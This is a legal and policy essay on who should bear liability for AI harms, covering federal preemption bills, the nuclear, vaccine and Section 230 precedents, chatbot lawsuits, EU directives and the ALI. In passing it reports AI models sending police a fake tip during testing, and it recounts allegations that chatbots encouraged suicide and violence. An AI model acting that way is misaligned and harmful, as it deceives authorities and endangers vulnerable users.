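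Ball's later draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, is much more favorable to tort law. It would have Congress declare that tort law suits fast-changing AI better than static regulations or licensing. Developers spending at least $1 billion on AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework, including the conditions under which they would stop training or deploying a model. Those with 25 million monthly users, or with models designed for children, would have to publish a behavior specification. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties.

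Under the draft, courts should consider how the developer distributed the model and who had both the technical ability and the legal authority to control it where the harm occurred. This might help a developer that had published a model's weights and could no longer shut down the copies. But the draft creates no new defense and does not change the burden of proof. It would also bar states for three years from imposing new duties on developers concerning algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health, to the extent that those duties regulate how companies build, test or release models.

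### What each federal proposal would displace

Federal law can preempt state AI statutes, state tort claims, or both. If Congress preempted only California's SB 53, the hospital patient could still sue for negligence. If it preempted tort claims against AI developers, her case against the lab would end.

Whether a federal statute displaces state tort claims can depend on a few words. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that when Congress displaced state "requirements" for certain approved medical devices, it displaced tort claims too, because a verdict in effect requires the manufacturer to act differently. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that a boating statute displacing a state "law or regulation" did not displace tort claims. Congress can remove most of the doubt about whether tort claims survive by including a savings clause that names the common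 law.

Ball's draft uses the phrase "law or regulation", which favors plaintiffs, and its opening findings list common law among the state laws to preserve. But its savings clause does not mention common law, and it protects general state laws only if they impose no obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release. Negligence law does impose such obligations. A court would probably still allow negligence suits, because the bill's stated purpose is to "clarify and reinforce" the common law, but the wording gives defendants an argument against those suits that they should not have.

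In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, and asked his advisers to draft legislation overriding the state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute or bar a tort claim, so the order's effect depended on the courts and Congress.

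The White House followed on March 20, 2026, with recommendations to Congress, which the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as a call for broad preemption of state AI laws, with light regulation through existing agencies. The framework would let states keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws. But it also says states should not penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This would not affect tort suits if "penalize" means only fines. If it includes damages, a fraud victim could not sue a developer that knew its safeguards would fail, and someone injured by a weapon could not sue a developer that carelessly released a model that helped build it. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law is most useful in these cases.

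Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released her own draft two days earlier. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* finds that the two differ on liability and preemption. Her draft would add liability for financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), its savings clause preserves any generally applicable law, "such as a body of common law". Some parts of the draft override conflicting state statutes, while others let states go further, so a company that wants uniform national rules would gain little from it. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* judged the draft unlikely to advance as written.

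Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It contains the first kind of preemption: for three years, it would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, lists common law remedies among the things the bill expressly does not preempt. Trahan told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that the savings clauses keep "the common law in full", so the existing cases against Meta and OpenAI would proceed. She said she would accept preemption only alongside the strongest possible federal standard, because preemption without one amounts to a moratorium.

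Some in both parties thought even this went too far. The draft would have displaced a California law requiring companies to disclose summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks on feedback, according to Capitol Releases, and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. Plaintiffs would lose the documents those state laws require but gain federal ones, since large developers would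 have to publish safety frameworks and redacted audit reports.

The bill's summary says the bill preserves "generally applicable laws" but does not mention common law, which the summary of the June draft did. Negligence is the standard example of a generally applicable law, so most claims look safe. The most likely exception is failure to warn. A plaintiff who argues that a developer should have told the public about a catastrophic risk is asking for disclosure, and the developer could reply that only Congress may now require it. A sentence expressly preserving the common law would prevent that dispute.

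The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would shield one group from tort claims, the federally licensed auditors that the largest developers would have to hire to assess whether their precautions are adequate. Nobody could sue an auditor over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury resulting from willful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual, and could not demand documents until the auditor had had a chance to seek dismissal. An auditor that followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

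The shield exists because few firms would audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. However, the developer pays the auditor, and an auditor that cannot be held liable for careless work has less reason to deliver bad news. The government could still revoke the auditor's license. As of September 17, 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

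Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report, wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also override state AI laws and let the government block a model's release. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. "Duty of care" is a tort term, but the bill might not let an injured person sue for a breach. If the government alone could enforce the duty and the bill also displaced state tort claims, victims would be worse off than they are today.

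### The administration turns to lawsuits

In autumn 2026, senior figures around President Trump began to present liability as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

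On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. Eastland (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the task force did not specify the consequences and that legal experts doubted existing law was strong enough.

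The turn to lawsuits is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the March framework opposed new state rules but left general law in place. The two positions also agree when an AI agent goes wrong by itself, since no third party has broken the law. They conflict when a criminal misuses a model. Bessent's remark, taken literally, would make the developer liable, while the March framework would stop states from penalizing the developer. The framework is still the better guide to what the White House would sign, because Bessent's remark to Congress was not a legislative proposal.

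The administration has been more consistently hostile to state AI statutes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026 that the White House called "unfixable". It died in the Utah Senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator. Most injured people have no federal claim, so the new emphasis on lawsuits would mean little unless the White House insisted that any preemption bill preserve state tort claims.

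### Nuclear plants, vaccines and websites

Congress has limited liability for whole industries, and both sides cite the results. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry pays after a reactor accident. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider compensation beyond that amount but does not guarantee any. In exchange for the cap, operators give up most of their defenses after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

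No American nuclear accident has cost enough to draw on the shared layer of coverage. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over Three Mile Island, the worst American reactor accident. But compensation for Japan's Fukushima disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the American cap on liability.

The shared layer is the most useful idea here for AI. It raises money that no single company has and gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. Ball suggests something similar as a long-term answer to catastrophic risks. However, about 95 reactors share the cost of the nuclear pool, while five frontier developers would each owe $3.2 billion to fill a $16 billion pool. That pool would cover 0.16% of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. Nuclear plants also need a federal license, and a regulator can shut them down. Giving AI developers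 the same cap without requiring a license would leave out the Act's main safeguard.

Vaccines provide the best evidence that fear of lawsuits can take a useful product off the market. In the 1980s, parents sued over injuries they attributed to a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American manufacturers stopped selling it, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault compensation program, which it funds with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

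An injured person must apply to the program before suing the manufacturer. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. The program pays medical costs, lost earnings, lawyers' fees and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. Someone who rejects the result can still sue, but in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the law bars all claims over defective vaccine design. It still allows claims over contaminated batches and some claims over inadequate warnings.

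By 2025 the program had paid more than $5 billion to roughly 12,000 people and dismissed about as many claims. Manufacturers stayed in the market, but victims have done less well than Congress intended, because cases often take years and inflation has cut the real value of the $250,000 cap by about two-thirds.

The vaccine program works because regulators approve each vaccine and researchers can list its known injuries. Nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose model, but one for a narrow product, such as an AI dosing agent, is more promising. It could include any serious bleed within a few days of an excessive dose, and all six patients in the earlier example would then be compensated without proving why the agent erred. AI developers have also kept releasing models with tort law in force, so Congress has no mass withdrawal of products from the market to reverse.

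COVID vaccines fall under a different law, the PREP Act, which offers victims much less. Its compensation program had paid only a few dozen of about 14,000 COVID claims by 2025. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act but provides no compensation fund for people injured after an auditor's mistake.

In 1996, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Someone defamed by a user can therefore sue the user but usually not the site. Courts soon read the law broadly. It gave victims nothing in exchange for limiting their right to sue. It has no damages cap, insurance requirement or compensation fund, and a site does not need to take reasonable care to qualify. Supporters credit it with making social media possible, and critics say it leaves companies little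 reason to deal with known abuse.

Section 230 probably does not protect most chatbot output, because it covers information provided by someone else, and a model composes its own answers. Extending it to AI would therefore give companies a new immunity for content their own products create. Blackburn's bill would instead repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. Trahan cites Section 230 as a mistake to avoid, because Congress never had to check whether it was working. For that reason, her June draft would have ended preemption after three years, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no expiry date.

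## Which route is more adaptable, predictable and democratic

People who would leave AI liability to judges say courts can apply old rules to a new technology without waiting for legislation. Since 2024, enough families have sued chatbot and social media companies to test this claim.

### What courts have decided

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google, alleging a defective product, negligence and failure to warn. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed seven months after Garcia filed it.

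Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks or of any way to block indecent content, but not for complaints about ideas the chatbots expressed. She also found that the developer owed a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, but Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage. FIRE, a free speech group, calls her analysis of this point cursory on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

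The ruling came quickly but resolved little. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. Her ruling binds no other judge, and Florida's own courts can read Florida law differently. She refused to let the companies appeal early, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning.

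Conway's line between design and content is also close to the one that Geistfeld considers useless for AI. Garcia satisfied it by pointing to features around the model. In the hospital example, a claim over a missing dose ceiling would pass Conway's test. But the wrong dose is information, so a judge who followed her might allow only a negligence claim over it.

The social media cases have reached juries. A woman known in court as K.G.M. said that features such as autoplay had addicted her to YouTube and Instagram as a child and worsened her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Google and Meta negligent and awarded her $3 million in damages, plus $3 million in punitive damages (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*). Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied a new trial in June and rejected the companies' Section 230 defense (Insurance Journal,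 2026, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*). Both companies have appealed. The verdict sets no precedent, but lawyers in thousands of similar suits will use it to estimate what their cases are worth.

Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, which left negligence, though many newspapers called this a products liability case. A month after that ruling, a federal judge in Oakland handling similar suits against the same companies ruled that some of the platforms' features could be products, so each side in a chatbot case can cite a California judge.

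A much larger award came under a statute. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, for misleading consumers about safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media* (2026). That amounts to 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law that the state legislature wrote decades before social media existed. A broadly worded statute can therefore cover new technology too, which weakens the claim that adaptability is unique to the common law.

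State attorneys general are now bringing similar claims against AI companies. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly for allegedly saying without basis that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

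Most of these cases may settle, as Meta's did. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial brought by four states, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). It agreed to restrict teenagers' late-night access and daily time on its apps, but admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement will probably change more behavior than any ruling so far, but it doesn't resolve whether the apps were defective, whether they harmed anyone or how far Section 230 protects them, so the next company to face such a suit can dispute all of this again.

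*Raine v. OpenAI* could produce a ruling on a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him, and they are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. OpenAI denies causation, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Even if both claims are true, a jury could still find that ChatGPT's design contributed to his death.

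That jury is a long way off. Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge combined Raine's case with a dozen others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, a year after the Raines sued, the court was still appointing the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Combining the cases should prevent 13 conflicting rulings in one state court system, but it cannot prevent a conflict with the federal courts. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a suit that concerns the same killing and makes the same legal claims as one of the state cases, Courthouse News reported.

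Misuse by criminals will be a harder test. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Conway's reasoning on duty would help the plaintiff because it rests on the risk a company creates by releasing a chatbot, but the judge in this case does not have to follow it.

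Judges have quickly let people sue, but they have been slow to make rules that other judges must follow. None of these rulings on chatbots comes from an appeals court. Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases, suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope.

### Europe's two directives

The European Union tried to answer these questions by legislation. In September 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward two directives, which instruct member states to change their national law. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and allowed judges to presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output.

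The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Several governments and much of the industry thought the EU's AI Act and new products liability rules were enough. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, blamed industry lobbying.

The other proposal passed in October 2024 as a revised Product Liability Directive. It defines software, including AI, as a product, except for free open-source software developed outside a business. A manufacturer stays responsible for defects that arise after the sale from updates or machine learning under its control.

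The rules on proof matter just as much. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company does not comply, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a product is defective and the injury is one that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume causation. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

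The six patients in the earlier example would probably all recover damages under these rules. A triple dose of blood thinner looks like an obvious malfunction, and a serious bleed is its typical result. None would have to show that careless training caused her overdose.

This is a clearer answer than any American court has given, but it came only after Europeans had argued for nearly 40 years over whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new directive also leaves the hardest question partly open. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that his European counterparts are struggling with the same problem as the ALI. He advised the Commission while it was developing the AI Act and says the Act's drafters had mainly autonomous vehicles and similar systems in mind, then had to rework the framework when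 generative AI arrived.

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, injured people there are left with the old rules, because they generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their legislature acts. France was ten years late with the 1985 directive. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after the deadline, so no court has yet applied them, and it will take years to learn how judges use the presumptions.

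### Self-driving cars as a test of predictability

Self-driving cars raised many of these issues a decade ago, and a company trying to predict its liability can learn something from them. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that existing doctrine worked for self-driving cars, though applying it felt like taking a final exam on everything he knew about products liability.

His 2017 article, *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that because one operating system drives a whole fleet, a court should judge the fleet's overall record rather than what one car did in one crash. He proposed that a manufacturer would satisfy its design duty by showing in testing that its cars are at least twice as safe as human drivers, and by warning buyers about the remaining risk. It would still be strictly liable for malfunctions, such as a crash caused by a coding error. Federal regulators could adopt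 the same testing and warning requirements, which would displace conflicting state tort rules and give manufacturers one national standard.

Suppose human drivers cause 12 deaths per billion miles, or 120 over 10 billion miles. If a manufacturer's automated cars caused 60 deaths over the same distance, the manufacturer would generally owe nothing for them unless a car had malfunctioned. The victims' families would have to rely on insurance.

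Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed nearly the opposite in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). They expected lawsuits over defects in automated driving to be slow and expensive. Under their proposal, once a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated, a statute would replace most tort suits over them with a compensation fund financed by the manufacturers. The fund would pay for any bodily injury arising from such a car's operation, whether or not the car was defective. In the example, it would compensate all 60 families. The fund would be more predictable than tort law because manufacturers can forecast crashes more easily than jury verdicts.

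Congress adopted neither plan. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have overridden state rules on the design of automated cars while preserving common law claims. A companion bill died in the Senate, partly because trial lawyers and some Democrats wanted it to ban forced arbitration. Congress had still not passed a general law on automated driving by early 2026. More than half the states have passed their own laws, but these mostly cover permits, insurance and who counts as the driver under traffic law, and largely leave injuries to tort law.

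*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) shows how that works. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran through an intersection into a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have allowed drivers to use Autopilot on such roads and had exaggerated what it could do, while Tesla blamed McGee.

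In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to $243 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal. The punitive award is less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation, within the single-digit ratio that the Supreme Court usually tolerates.

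Few people predicted this result. Tesla had won two California jury trials over Autopilot in 2023, and it turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million. Even with experienced lawyers and access to its own data, Tesla misjudged the result by a factor of four. The statutes above would not have helped much, because both were for self-driving cars, and Autopilot requires an attentive driver. A general rule leaves a jury to decide how to divide fault between a person and a machine.

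The law also varies between states. A federal judge who dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings said that New York law requires physical injury for products liability, so K.G.M. might have lost there (Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*).

An insurer can tolerate surprising verdicts if it can estimate its average losses. In a 2024 study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted nine liability claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis. They estimated that human drivers would have produced 78 and 26. Waymo has expanded under ordinary tort law, so tort law seems predictable enough for a business with good accident data. Frontier models have no comparable data, because nobody can list all their uses or count the harmless ones. Even if a statute fixed the amount a developer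 pays per injury, the developer would still not know how many injuries to expect.

### The ALI as a private lawmaker

Voters did not choose the ALI's members and cannot remove them. This mattered less when a Restatement mainly reported what courts had done. The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA) argues on its web page *American Law Institute* that the ALI has changed from a scholarly body into an advocacy group that proposes new kinds of liability. ATRA campaigns to limit lawsuits, but Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar complaint in 2015, that modern Restatements often describe what their authors want the law to be.

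The worst fight was over the Restatement on liability insurance, which the ALI approved in 2018. Kyle Logue, who now proposes a federal compensation scheme for some AI injuries, helped write it. Insurers objected to several rules, including one that makes an insurer liable for carelessly choosing the lawyer who defends its customer, and took their objections to state legislatures. Ohio declared in 2018 that the text "does not constitute the public policy of this state", and Arkansas and North Dakota also passed laws against it. Texas went further in 2019 and told its courts that no ALI Restatement is controlling. In *Reflections on a Shared Endeavor*, written as he prepared to step down as ALI president in 2026, David Levi called some of the opposition "unfair attacks" and said the Restatement is now a standard text.

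Business groups objected that the consumer contracts Restatement expanded liability, while consumer advocates and more than 20 state attorneys general objected that it made it too easy for companies to bind people to online terms that nobody reads. The Restatement's reporters had supported their rules by counting court decisions. Adam Levitin and colleagues, in *The Faulty Foundation of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2019), checked those cases and argued that many did not support the rules. The ALI approved a revised text in 2022.

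Critics could make this charge more strongly against the AI project, because there are few AI decisions to count. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that the roughly 60 advisers include general counsel from the leading labs, which will be defendants under whatever rules emerge. The advisers can read and criticize early drafts that the public cannot see.

Geistfeld argues that the group is highly representative, though it could never be perfectly so, and that a one-sided text would carry less weight. That is plausible, since plaintiffs' lawyers and judges also advise. The ALI expects its members to set aside their clients' interests. But a lab's general counsel is there because of what she knows from her job, and it is hard to see how she could set aside her employer's interests. Publishing the drafts and the advisers' comments would answer more of the criticism than assuring people again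 that the group is balanced.

An ALI text has no force until a court adopts it, and courts sometimes refuse. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Florida rejected the 1990s products Restatement's requirement that plaintiffs show a safer alternative design, and kept the consumer expectations test from section 402A. Most states also elect their supreme court judges or let voters decide whether to keep them, so state common law is more democratic than it may look. Legislatures can reject an ALI text too, as Ohio's did with the insurance text in a single sentence.

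Still, Ohio acted because insurers had the money and motive to lobby. Developers will do the same if the ALI's AI rules favor victims. Trial lawyers may lobby against rules that favor developers, but most future victims do not yet know that the rules will affect them. Legislatures are therefore probably a better check on rules that increase liability than on rules that limit it.

The same imbalance affects statutes. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group on the other side. Lobbying is a normal part of democracy, and voters can punish a legislator who gives in to it, though not an ALI reporter.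 But when the companies that a law would govern pay for both sides of the campaign, the law's passage is weaker evidence of what the public wants.

Legislative inaction is harder to interpret. Congress may have left AI injuries to tort law because members are content with it, because they disagree or because lobbyists have blocked every alternative. The bipartisan liability bills suggest that at least some members are not content. A legislature has a better claim than the ALI to decide who should pay, but only if it passes a law. Until then, a bill has no more legal force than an ALI draft, and a court still has to rule on the Raines' case.
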